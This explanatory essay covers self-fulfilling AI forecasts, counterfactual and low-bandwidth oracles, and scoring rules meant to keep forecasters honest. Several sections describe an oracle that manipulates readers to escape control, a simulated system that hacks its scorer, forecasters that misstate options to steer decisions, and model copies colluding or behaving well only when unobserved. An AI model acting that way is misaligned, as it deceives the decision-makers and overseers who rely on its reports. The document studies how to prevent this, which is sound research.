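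None of these cases is known to have involved an AI forecaster. A bot that can only submit probabilities cannot edit a map or hold a call with investors, and Metaculus requires bot makers to let its staff inspect their code. Trading bots have more opportunity to interfere, because they can place orders and profit from the result. But an AI that does nothing wrong can still have a distorted record. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from Polymarket, so if someone tampers with the settlement of one of them, a bot that correctly predicted the real event could score worse than one that didn't.

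## Can a record be built from forecasts that nobody acted on?

A forecaster could demonstrate foresight by recording forecasts, withholding them from anyone who could act on them until the outcome is known, and then scoring them. But nobody can use a forecast while it is withheld. The forecaster might also put all its effort into the withheld forecasts, since only those count toward its record, and be careless with the rest. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle deals with both problems by randomly deciding, after the system has answered, whether anyone will read the answer.

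### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about their system. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it would get the highest possible reward by escaping human control, and at least one of the messages it could send would lead to its release. Their procedure for a single question is:

1. The operators ask about some quantity F that will later become known, such as a company's profit.
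2. The system gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic program waits until F is known and rewards the system according to how close o was.
5. Otherwise, the operators switch the system off with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

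where I is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as the squared error with a minus sign in front.

The system is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where the answer goes unread. In that world the answer can't affect F, which restores the assumption that makes proper scoring rules reward honesty. The system also has nothing to gain from manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when its answer is read.

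Scoring only forecasts that nobody acted on would solve two of the earlier problems. In the bank example, any of three forecasts would be correct if published, but a run has only one probability if the system publishes nothing, so the system cannot choose among outcomes. The agency that warned of outbreaks at 90% would get an expected Brier score of 0.09 on its withheld warnings, however many outbreaks its public warnings prevented.

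Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. If investors saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. The network learnt only from cases where the prediction was hidden, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones. For a company that would earn 6 without a prediction, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. The only prediction that would be correct if published is 10.5.

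The same paper proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read. It has to choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no", so it can't compose a persuasive message. If it is asked which of m companies' shares will do best next week, the reward could be (m − r)/(m − 1), where r is the rank of the company it names. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

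A short list of possible answers prevents manipulation through wording, but the answer can still affect the outcome. For example, investors might buy whichever share the system names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the system gives one. The bank run is not such a question, because a list containing 10%, 60% and 90% would still let the system determine what happens to the bank.

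### A simulation of four designs

In 2019 Armstrong compared these ideas in a simulation. The system predicts a number between −5 and 5, and its prediction affects both the average outcome and how widely outcomes vary. The average outcome equals the prediction at two fixed points, −2 and 4. Small errors shrink near 4 and grow near −2. Armstrong also gave a perfect score to any prediction of almost exactly 2.5, to represent hacking the scoring system or tricking the people who run it.

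One version of the system did not account for its own influence. It started with a random prediction, then predicted the average of all outcomes so far at each of 10,000 steps. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, it converged to the fixed point at 4. In the other 30.7%, it stopped at −5, the lowest prediction allowed, and would have kept falling without that limit. Since 70% of the possible starting points lie above −2, a run's starting point probably largely determined its result.

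| Version | Final prediction | Expected squared error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 4 (69.3% of runs) or −5 (30.7%) | 16 or 9 |
| Picks the best of 11 whole numbers | −2 (50.3%) or −3 (49.7%) | 1 |
| Picks the best of 101 numbers | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 1 | 2 |

The version that didn't account for its influence was less accurate after it settled than while it was learning. A prediction of 4 is right on average, but the outcomes that follow it have a standard deviation of 4. The version with 11 options, which represents the low-bandwidth oracle, didn't find the cheat only because 2.5 wasn't one of them. With 101 options, the system found the cheat and used it every time.

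The counterfactual oracle learnt only from the tenth of cases in which a random draw replaced its prediction with zero. It quickly learnt that outcomes average 1 in those cases, and it gained nothing from the cheat, which works only if the prediction of 2.5 is published. But publishing a prediction of 1 moves the average outcome to 2, so its error on published predictions is larger than the low-bandwidth version's. Armstrong chose the response curve to bring out these behaviours, so the percentages are not evidence of how often real systems would behave this way.

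### When people read an answer meant for nobody

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, which may not be what its readers want to know. For the country road that jams 90% of the time without a forecast, the oracle answers 90%, and its withheld forecasts score well. If every driver reads that answer, the chance of a jam falls to 18%, and those who believed it will usually have taken the slower road unnecessarily. The withheld and public answers agree only if the forecast has no influence, so a good record on withheld forecasts doesn't guarantee good public ones.

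For a warning, the withheld answer is closer to what people need, because a health ministry deciding whether to act wants to know what will happen if it doesn't. But people may act for other reasons even when nobody reads the forecast. The Pittsburgh hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care without any forecast, so those patients would have been rated low-risk even in a withheld forecast.

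### How many forecasts to hide

All the evidence comes from the hidden cases, so there have to be enough of them. Suppose a forecaster answers 500 questions a year, correctly gives each event a 70% chance, and hides one forecast in ten. Each forecast scores either 0.09 or 0.49, and the average of a year's 50 hidden forecasts has a standard error of about 0.026. That is more than the superforecasters' advantage of about 0.017 over the market price on ForecastBench. Getting the standard error down to half that advantage would take about nine years. (Comparing two forecasters on the same questions usually takes fewer, because some of the luck cancels out.)

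Training an AI this way has a similar difficulty. In an online discussion titled *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a critic points out that a system which rarely gets feedback will learn very slowly, and that the zero rewards in between might teach it the wrong lesson. Others reply that developers could skip the public cases instead of scoring them as zero, and could train the system on past events first. Another proposal is to give the system every open question on Metaculus at once and, if the draw hides its answers, score it by the points it would have earned.

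Training only on past events, whose outcomes the system can't affect, would be simpler. But Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* lists two weaknesses of a fixed set of old data: it becomes less relevant as the world changes, and it may contain accidental patterns that don't hold later. Random hiding helps with both, because the hidden questions come from the same stream as the public ones. The system also has to answer before the draw, so it can't limit careful work to the questions that will be scored.

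The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* makes this case for random hiding but disputes Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are safe. As with training on old questions, the system might learn a goal other than scoring well on the current question. It could then behave perfectly whenever its answers are hidden and still try to influence people when they read them.

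### Several forecasters at once

Hiding one forecaster's answer achieves little if people can read another's. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second's answer. Under the rules of *Contest*, a competition that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, entrants generally couldn't use several oracles on the same problem.

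Forecasters would have to coordinate to follow this advice. If five of them each independently hide a tenth of their forecasts, all five will be silent on only one question in 100,000. If they shared one random draw, all five would be silent on one question in ten. Competing companies have little reason to agree to this, and market prices would still be public.

Withholding a forecast removes only that forecast's effect on the outcome, and other forecasts can still influence it. If forecasts from four bots and a betting market have already frightened a bank's depositors, a fifth bot's hidden forecast may score well only because it predicted the effect of the other five.

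A website that repeatedly forecasts the same election would also have to withhold all of those forecasts until the result is known. If it hid Monday's forecast but published Tuesday's, readers would still learn most of what it had hidden.

### The cost of withholding a warning

Suppose an agency faces 100 threatened outbreaks, each with a 90% chance of happening if nobody acts, and its warnings always prevent the outbreak, as in the Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues. If the agency withholds ten of its warnings, it should expect nine outbreaks. No health ministry should accept nine outbreaks to get evidence about the agency's skill from ten forecasts.

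The agency could instead hide forecasts more often when little is at stake. It might hide half of its forecasts about minor outbreaks and 1% of those about dangerous ones, then weight each hidden forecast by one divided by its chance of being hidden. The weighted average is a fair estimate for all the agency's forecasts. But each hidden forecast about a dangerous outbreak would count as much as 50 hidden forecasts about minor ones, so one lucky result could dominate the record. If the agency never hides forecasts about dangerous outbreaks, its withheld record contains no evidence about those forecasts.

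People also have to trust that the draw is random. If they suspect that the agency withholds its most alarming forecasts, they may treat its silence as a warning.

### Measuring influence by publishing half the forecasts

Withheld forecasts can also help measure how much publishing a forecast influences the event. Suppose a forecaster gives many similar events a 70% chance, and a coin toss decides which forecasts to publish. If the events happen 67.5% of the time after withheld forecasts and 72.5% after published ones, publication has probably raised their chance by about five percentage points. The coin toss leaves no other systematic difference between the two groups.

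With few questions, a gap of that size could easily be luck. If p is the average probability and d is the shift to be detected, the number of questions needed in each half is approximately

n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p)/d².

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when publication has no effect and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). For a five-point shift around 70%, n is 2 × 7.85 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 1,300.

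| Shift in the true probability | Questions needed in each half |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 |
| 10 points | 330 |
| 5 points | 1,300 |
| 2 points | 8,200 |
| 1 point | 33,000 |

The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament for bots would be enough to detect a shift of about 15 points, even if all the events had probabilities near 70%. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten about the same event, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and the forecaster publishes or hides whole groups, detecting a five-point shift would take about 2,500 questions in each half.

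Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study a bolder experiment in which chance decides the forecast itself. Each case gets a random prediction of 0 or 1, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes of the two groups. Comparing cases that an expert labelled 1 with those labelled 0 would not be enough, because the expert presumably had reasons to expect different outcomes.

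Their formula puts the smallest workable group for the five-point shift at about 645 cases, half the number above. At that size, the expected difference just reaches statistical significance, so chance would hide a real effect about half the time. They call effects too small to detect with a given number of cases "regions of indistinguishability". By their formula, 100 cases per group can't reliably reveal a shift of less than about 13 points around 70%, and 10,000 can't reliably reveal one of less than about 1.3 points.

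Random predictions would be hard to defend in a hospital, where a false prediction of death could lead doctors to stop treatment. Publishing a random half of the forecasts is easier to defend, because people see only forecasts that the forecaster believes. But it compares publishing a forecast with publishing nothing, which doesn't give the slope of the response function. To estimate the slope, the forecaster could add five points to a random half of its forecasts and subtract five from the rest. With an influence of 0.3, the true probabilities in the two halves would differ by only three points. Detecting that difference would take about 3,700 questions in each half, and every published forecast would be deliberately wrong.

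Opposite reactions can also cancel out. If publication raises the chance of half the events by five percentage points and lowers the chance of the rest by five, the published and withheld groups will look the same on average, however many questions there are. Gower-Winter and Krempl avoid this problem by assuming that the effect is the same in every case. A forecaster can partly allow for it by analysing high and low forecasts separately, since self-fulfilling forecasts tend to make likely events more likely and unlikely events less likely.

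### Finding influence in ordinary records

Few organisations would agree to randomise their forecasts. A lender, for example, would have to charge people random interest rates, which regulators are unlikely to allow. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* therefore examines when ordinary records are enough to measure a forecast's effect. The records must at least include the forecasts, the data behind them and the outcomes. Even then, it is usually impossible to separate a forecast's effect from that of the data behind it, but the paper identifies three conditions that can make this possible.

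Some forecasts already contain randomness. For example, a company might add noise to protect people's privacy. Similar people then get slightly different forecasts, and an investigator can compare their outcomes. But if the noise only moves forecasts a few points around 70%, the investigator can't use it to learn the effect of a forecast of 20%.

Using a forecasting model more complicated than the process it predicts can also help separate the forecast's effect from the direct effect of the data. Suppose the data are a single number x, its direct effect on the outcome is linear, and the forecast is x + x². If outcomes follow 2.5x + 0.5x², the curved part must come from people's reactions to the forecast, so each unit of forecast adds 0.5 to the outcome. If the forecast had been just x, outcomes would follow 2.5x, and nobody could tell how much of that was due to the forecast. The method fails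 if x itself has a curved effect, which an investigator would have to rule out on other grounds.

Cut-offs offer another way to estimate a label's effect. If an employment office labels everyone with a predicted risk above 50% as "high risk", people at 49% and 51% are nearly alike but get different labels. A jump in outcomes at the cut-off is then probably the effect of the label. The label may affect someone at 80% differently, so the result may not apply far from the cut-off.

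In experiments with census data and simulated reactions, any one of these conditions was enough for a model to learn the effect of forecasts. When none of them held, adding past forecasts to the model's inputs made its predictions about a new forecasting system worse. A record that includes every forecast can therefore still mislead an investigator who doesn't check the conditions.

### Performative power

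A regulator may want to know how much a company could change people's behaviour, whatever it has done so far. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for this:

P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average of dist(z, z_f).

Here z describes a person's present behaviour, z_f describes their behaviour if the company took action f, and dist is the size of the difference between the two. The average is over everyone the company deals with. For a navigation company, an action could be a change to its traffic forecasts, and dist could be 1 for a driver who would switch roads and 0 for one who wouldn't. If the most effective change would make 30% of drivers switch, the company's performative power is 0.3.

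A single experiment gives a lower bound on performative power, even though nobody can test every possible action. If one modest change makes 8% of drivers switch, performative power is at least 0.08. An investigator can find this bound without knowing what the company is trying to achieve or how its market works.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering people. A company with little of this power can do nearly as well by fitting its model to existing data. This would be useful reassurance about an AI forecaster, but it requires an upper bound on performative power. Experiments provide only lower bounds, so they can show that a company has the power to steer people much more easily than they can show that it doesn't.

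A forecast can also change what people do without changing the outcome it predicts. For example, an election forecast might keep equal numbers of each side's supporters at home, which would leave the winner the same.

### Errors that carry over between versions

A long track record usually covers several versions of a forecaster, each trained on outcomes that earlier versions influenced. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how errors accumulate in this situation. An error in one version changes how people behave, which changes the data for the next version. For a single number, the variance of the error in each new version is

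V(new) = g² × V(old) + σ²,

where σ² comes from the limited sample in the current round and g is the share of an error that carries over to the next version. For the bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, g is 0.6. If the sampling error in each round is one percentage point, the total error grows to about 1.25 points. With an influence of 0.9, it would be 2.3 points.

In one simulation, a lender's high interest rates drove away low-risk borrowers. The lender's model was retrained over several rounds, and 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, were calculated for the performatively stable value. When borrowers reacted strongly, the interval from a single round of training contained that value only 4.43% of the time. After 20 rounds, the interval contained it 92.11% of the time when calculated without accounting for inherited errors, and 96.60% of the time when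 calculated with them. When borrowers reacted weakly, inherited errors made almost no difference, but the interval from a single round still contained the stable value only 81.98% of the time.

These corrections require a lot of data. The simulation with strong reactions used 10,000 new outcomes in each of 20 rounds, or 200,000 in total. Unless investigators already know how people's behaviour depends on the model, they must also release slightly altered versions of it to find out.

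### Why single events resist these methods

A national election produces only one outcome, so a forecaster that published half of its forecasts of US presidential elections and withheld the other half would need more than 10,000 years to collect 1,300 of each. The way voters react to forecasts would also change over that time.

Investigators could instead publish a forecast in a random half of the country's districts. This might show how the forecast affects turnout, but people in different districts talk to each other, and they all elect the same president. Most of the methods above assume that each case responds only to its own forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that even car navigation doesn't easily fit this assumption, because a driver's journey depends on what the system told other drivers.

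A small trial of a forecast can suggest the opposite of what happens when everyone acts on it. If a navigation system tells 20 drivers that the country road is faster, they get home early and the forecast comes true, but if it tells every driver, the road jams and the forecast fails. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, treat this as the worst case for a learner, in which predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the wider population. They find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

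A forecaster can withhold its forecast of a national election until after the vote. To prove later that it didn't alter the forecast, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the file beforehand without revealing the contents. The forecast then counts as evidence of foresight, but it is only one data point and doesn't show how publishing it would have affected the election.

To get a larger sample, the forecaster would have to predict smaller events, such as local elections or minor outbreaks. Skill at predicting these may carry over to national elections and pandemics, although that is an assumption. An estimate of how much forecasts influence events is less likely to carry over, because a pandemic forecast has a far larger audience, and some of its readers can close schools and borders.

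## Do conditional forecasts or competing forecasters solve the problem?

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each decision someone might make, and the forecaster's score depends only on the probability for the decision they do make. Unlike a withheld forecast, it reaches people in time for them to act on it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects temperatures under several air pollution scenarios and so doesn't have to guess what governments will do.

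Conditional forecasts resolve the distancing case, where officials acted on any forecast above 50%, so any single forecast probability would be wrong. The forecaster instead publishes a 100% chance of a wave if officials do nothing and a 0% chance if they impose distancing. Officials impose distancing and no wave comes, which matches the second forecast. The first is also correct, since doing nothing would have led to a wave. The forecasts still influenced the outcome, but only through the officials' decision, and each forecast already assumes a particular decision.

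### When the public reacts directly

This works only if, once the decision is fixed, the forecast has no other path to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues write the condition as

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the decision, and do(F) means that someone publishes the forecast F. In other words, for any given decision, publishing a different forecast would make no difference to the chance of the outcome. They call this "forecast-invariance", and they also assume that no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome.

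Their Theorem 1 assumes we know which things affect which others, but not how strongly or in what direction. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist if and only if every path from the forecast to the outcome runs through the decision. If there is another path, people's reactions along it might make every forecast wrong.

In a real epidemic, the forecast can also affect the outcome because the public can read it. Suppose frightened people stay at home even if officials do nothing, and the chance of a wave in that case is 0.9 − 0.5q, where q is the published forecast for it. If the forecaster publishes 90%, the true chance is 45%. Only a forecast of 60% is correct, so the forecaster must again find a fixed point, as with an ordinary forecast.

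Bank runs are a harder case for conditional forecasts. A forecaster could tell a regulator that there is a 90% chance of a run without a rescue and a 5% chance with one. If depositors see the first number, they may withdraw their money before the regulator decides whether to mount a rescue. National elections often have no single decision to condition on, since millions of voters each make their own.

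A forecaster can add the public's behaviour to the condition, for example by predicting what happens if officials do nothing and people cut their contacts by a fifth. But each addition multiplies the number of forecasts, and readers have to work out which one applies to them. The conditions also have to be detailed enough to stop the forecaster from influencing the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, gives the example of a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. If he doesn't specify the dish, the forecaster can still affect what he orders, and so how much he enjoys it.

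### A lie that nobody tests

Even when the condition holds, conditional forecasts give forecasters a new reason to lie. Suppose policy A would succeed with probability 60% and policy B with probability 10%. The decision-maker picks the policy with the better forecast, and the forecaster gets a Brier score only for that policy.

| Published forecasts | Policy chosen | True chance of success | Expected Brier score |
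|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

Lower scores are better, so the forecaster gains by lying about A. Nobody tries A, so nobody finds out that the 5% was false. The forecast for B was honest, and policies that this forecaster gives a 10% chance succeed 10% of the time. Its track record will show excellent scores and perfect calibration, while the decision-maker keeps choosing policies that usually fail.

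The forecaster gains from the lie because B's chance of success is further from 50%, which makes B easier to predict. With two policies, it gains by hiding the better one whenever their chances of success add up to less than 100%. It has no reason to lie if A would succeed 95% of the time and B 40%, but it would hide a treatment that cures 30% of patients to get doctors to choose one that cures 2%.

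A hospital example from *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that this can undo the benefit of asking for conditional forecasts. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, because the patients then get no extra care and die 90% of the time. If it asks for the risk both with and without extra care, honest answers lead to extra care and a score of 0.16, where lower is better. Claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90% leads to no extra care and a score of 0.09, so the forecaster again scores best when 90% of the patients die.

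Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule makes honesty the forecaster's best policy in every case. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be written without specifying which outcomes are good.

Suppose a policy either succeeds or fails, and let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast that it will succeed with probability p, where higher scores are better. To keep the forecaster from gaining by getting a worse policy chosen, G must never fall as p rises. But a symmetric rule gives the same score for being correctly certain of failure as for being correctly certain of success, so G(0) = G(1). G must therefore be constant, which means the rule doesn't reward accuracy.

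So a solution has to drop at least one of the assumptions. The decision-maker can sometimes choose an option other than the one that looks best, use a scoring rule that takes into account which outcomes are good, calculate the score from more than one outcome, or use more than one forecaster.

### Leaving the decision partly to chance

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which traders bet on what would happen under each option and the organisers cancel the bets on options that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader could exploit such a market. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last trader knows that solar's chance is really 1/3, and agrees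 with the market about wind.

Traders in this market earn the amount by which they improve on the previous forecast. If the last trader honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company picks solar, and she earns money for correcting the solar forecast. She can therefore profit from knowing that solar is the worse investment only by misleading the company into choosing it.

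The remedy is for the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. Chen and colleagues compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that he never marks. If he might mark any of them, and gives more weight to the ones he is less likely to mark, a student's expected grade is the same as if he had marked them all.

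Suppose the decision-maker takes the better-looking policy 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and each Brier score is divided by the probability of taking that policy. A score for the unlikely policy then counts 20 times as much as the raw score. The forecaster's expected score is the sum of its Brier scores on both policies, as if the decision-maker had tried both. An honest forecaster expects 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, where lower is better. One that falsely gives 5% for A expects 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63, so lying now leads to a worse score. Both the random choice and the division are necessary. With the random choice alone, the liar would still do better, with an expected score of 0.11 against 0.23.

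The drawback is that she sometimes has to take the worse policy. In this case her chance of success falls from 60% to 57.5%, which may be worth it. But Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen, including the terrible ones, and few health ministries would agree to do nothing about one dangerous outbreak in every twenty. Making that chance smaller reduces the damage but increases the weights. At one in a thousand, a single bad forecast could count a thousand times as much as its raw score and outweigh the rest of the record.

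*Joint Scoring Rules* adds that people often can't commit to taking a bad option, and may not know exactly how likely they are to take it. An AI trained this way would also need enormous amounts of data to learn from options that are almost never taken.

The method suits small, frequent decisions better, such as which of two web pages to show. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated it in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, using AI agents that each held part of the information. In a contextual bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between options, the best option depends on the circumstances, and the system sees only the result of the option it chose. Scoring the agents this way let them learn to solve such problems. That is encouraging, but the simulation doesn't test whether people would accept having chance pick the wrong option.

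### Paying the forecaster for good results

A decision-maker who only wants to know what to do can ask for a recommendation instead. Chen and colleagues show that she can get an honest one without choosing her action at random, for instance when she wants the action with the highest expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts what will happen if she takes it.

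The simplest such rule rewards the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out. The forecaster then wants the decision-maker to choose A, because A is more likely to succeed. But this rule doesn't reward accuracy. A forecaster who gives A a 99% chance and B a 1% chance gets the same reward as one who gives the correct 60% and 10%, since both lead to A.

Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small reward for accuracy on the option taken. The reward must be small enough that the forecaster would never give up a better result for it, so they assume that the decision-maker knows a minimum gap between the expected results of any two options. In the example with A and B, an easier way is to give the forecaster one point if the policy succeeds and subtract the Brier score either way. An honest forecaster then gets 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while one that hides A gets 0.1 − 0.09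 = 0.01. For any correct forecast p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with the chance of success, so the forecaster never gains by getting a worse policy chosen.

One could also split the job between two forecasters. The first recommends a policy and earns a share of the result. Once the recommendation is final, the second sees it, predicts the result, and earns a normal accuracy score. The second can't steer the decision because it has already been made.

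All these rules require someone to say in advance how good each outcome would be, which is easy for profit and hard for almost anything a government does. A hospital that pays forecasters based on patient survival will get advice that ignores pain and cost. *Joint Scoring Rules* also raises the possibility that the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or her ability to report it. If the forecaster's pay depends on the decision-maker saying she is satisfied, the forecaster gains as much from an outcome that makes her say so falsely as from one that satisfies her.

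They also make track records harder to compare. A forecaster who advises on easy problems will have better results than an equally accurate one who advises on hard problems, so their scores depend partly on which clients they have.

### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues' other remedy also applies to conditional forecasts. It removes unpredictability from the score, leaving only the forecast's error. The decision-maker collects several outcomes that followed the same forecasts and estimates the error separately for each decision she took.

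The forecaster in the example then expects a score of zero if it is honest, because it is right about A, and also if it hides A, because it is right about B. It no longer gains by lying, but it doesn't lose either, so this score wouldn't stop it from lying if it had some other reason to prefer B.

The decision-maker can break the tie by randomly taking the worse-looking policy 5% of the time. She will then sometimes try A after the false forecast, which raises the liar's expected error to 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.6)² = 0.015. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this doesn't multiply any score by 20, and she doesn't need to know the exact chance of each decision. But she now needs at least two outcomes for each decision she takes, which means waiting for about 40 cases on average for a policy she takes 5% of the time.

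### Two forecasters with opposite scores

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters for conditional forecasts and scoring each forecaster against the others. With two forecasters, each one's score is the other's Brier score minus its own, so the two scores always add up to zero.

Both forecasters face the same event, so subtracting one's Brier score from the other's cancels the part that comes from the event's unpredictability. Getting the decision-maker to choose an easy-to-predict policy improves both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains an advantage. Subtracting the scores has much the same effect as scoring only the error, but it works with a single outcome.

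In the simplest version, the decision-maker compares the policies using the more favourable forecast for each and chooses the one that looks best. The table uses the same two policies, with true chances of 60% and 10%.

| Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Policy chosen | Forecaster 1's expected score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% | A 60%, B 10% | A | 0 |
| A 5%, B 10% | A 60%, B 10% | A | −0.30 |
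| A 60%, B 90% | A 60%, B 10% | B | −0.64 |
| A 5%, B 10% | A 5%, B 10% | B | 0 |

Giving too low a forecast for A fails if the rival is honest, because the decision-maker uses the rival's 60%. Giving too high a forecast for B gets B chosen, but the exaggerated forecast is then scored. If both forecasters understate A, they tie, but either could gain 0.30 by reporting the truth instead.

The theorem covers two or more forecasters and any number of options. In every Nash equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest. A second theorem shows that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to choose it by accident.

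Competition does much less to keep forecasts for the other options accurate. If both forecasters are right about A, one of them could put B at 0% or 50% and lose nothing. The rival could punish this only by getting B chosen, which would require claiming that B has more than a 60% chance, and that claim would be at least as wrong. Under the logarithmic score, however, a forecaster who puts B at 0% risks an infinite loss, so the rival would be willing to exaggerate B's chances to get it chosen.

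A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for several options can choose randomly among them, as in Chen and colleagues' method. With competing forecasters, she needs to randomize only among the options she would be willing to try if she knew the truth, so she doesn't have to risk a catastrophe to keep the other forecasts honest.

She can also handle a long list of options by splitting it in half, asking which half contains the best option, and repeating with that half, so a thousand options take about ten rounds.

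### What the experiments found

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world of eight possible actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker was more likely to take actions whose forecasts looked good. The training deliberately accounted for how each forecast affected the decision, which is the kind of training most likely to teach steering.

Without competition, the networks became accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. When the networks competed under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising. Hudson suggests that misreporting reinforces itself during training, because the worse a network's forecast for an action becomes, the more the network gains by preventing the decision-maker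 from taking it.

A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer the decision with their forecasts. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed this behavior faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. Hudson guesses that zero-sum training led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. The results held under several changes to the setup, such as replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score. But the networks were tiny and the environment was artificial, so the experiments mainly confirm that the mathematical results hold when networks are actually trained.

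### When one forecaster knows more

The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If they did, they might not need to compete. In practice, forecasters will disagree because they know different things.

A better-informed forecaster can still gain by steering the decision. Suppose policy A has a 40% chance of success, as both forecasters know. Policy B has a 35% chance, which the first forecaster knows, but the second thinks it is 15%. If both report what they believe, the decision-maker takes A and they tie. If the first forecaster says 41% for B instead, the decision-maker takes B. The first forecaster is then wrong by 6 points and the second by 20, so the first expects to gain 0.2² − 0.06² = 0.036. Like the trader who knew about solar power, the first forecaster gains from its knowledge only if the decision-maker tries the option its rival has misjudged.

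The damage is limited, because the forecaster has to overstate how good B is by more than the difference between the policies, and is penalized for doing so. It would gain nothing if B were more than 20 points worse than A. So when forecasters have nearly the same information, competition should still prevent the worst lies, but not all lies.

Always believing the more favourable forecast is also odd. A minister who hears 60% from one adviser and 5% from another may not be willing to ignore the second. Hudson shows that averaging works as well when there are two forecasters and the decision-maker has fairly ordinary preferences. With more forecasters, averaging can fail. If nineteen out of twenty put A at 0% and B at 10%, the last one can raise A's average to at most 5%, so she can't get A chosen and can't gain by telling the truth. Several honest forecasters together could get A chosen,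 so in this case it would help if they could cooperate.

### Rivals that share a model

AI forecasters will often be variations on the same language model. Zero-sum training still worked in Hudson's experiments, even though one network produced both forecasts. The training procedure adjusted each forecast while holding the other fixed.

A capable system might not think about its rival that way. If two copies of a model each expect the other to do whatever they do, they will see only two possibilities, that both are honest or that both hide A. Each scores zero either way, so their scores give them no reason to lie or to tell the truth, and even a slight preference for B could decide what they report. They might have that preference if, for instance, a company that sells B trained them both.

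Ordinary collusion is harder because the scores always add up to zero, so the conspirators can't earn anything to share. Each can also gain by betraying the other. One independent forecaster is enough to expose them if the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast. If two copies put A at 5% and a third forecaster honestly says 60%, the decision-maker takes A and the third forecaster gains 0.30.

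Honest mistakes that all the forecasters share are probably a more common problem. If every system learned from the same articles that A never works, they will all give A a 5% chance of working, and nobody will try it. They will all score zero, just as they would if they had all been right, because zero-sum scores only measure how forecasters compare with each other.

Competition also doesn't help much when the public reacts directly to a forecast. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, two forecasters both score zero whether they both publish 90% or both publish 10%. Their scores therefore give them no reason to prefer the forecast that makes the bank more likely to survive.

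### How well AI systems answer "if" questions

The remedies for lying would be of limited use if AI systems were bad at conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions.

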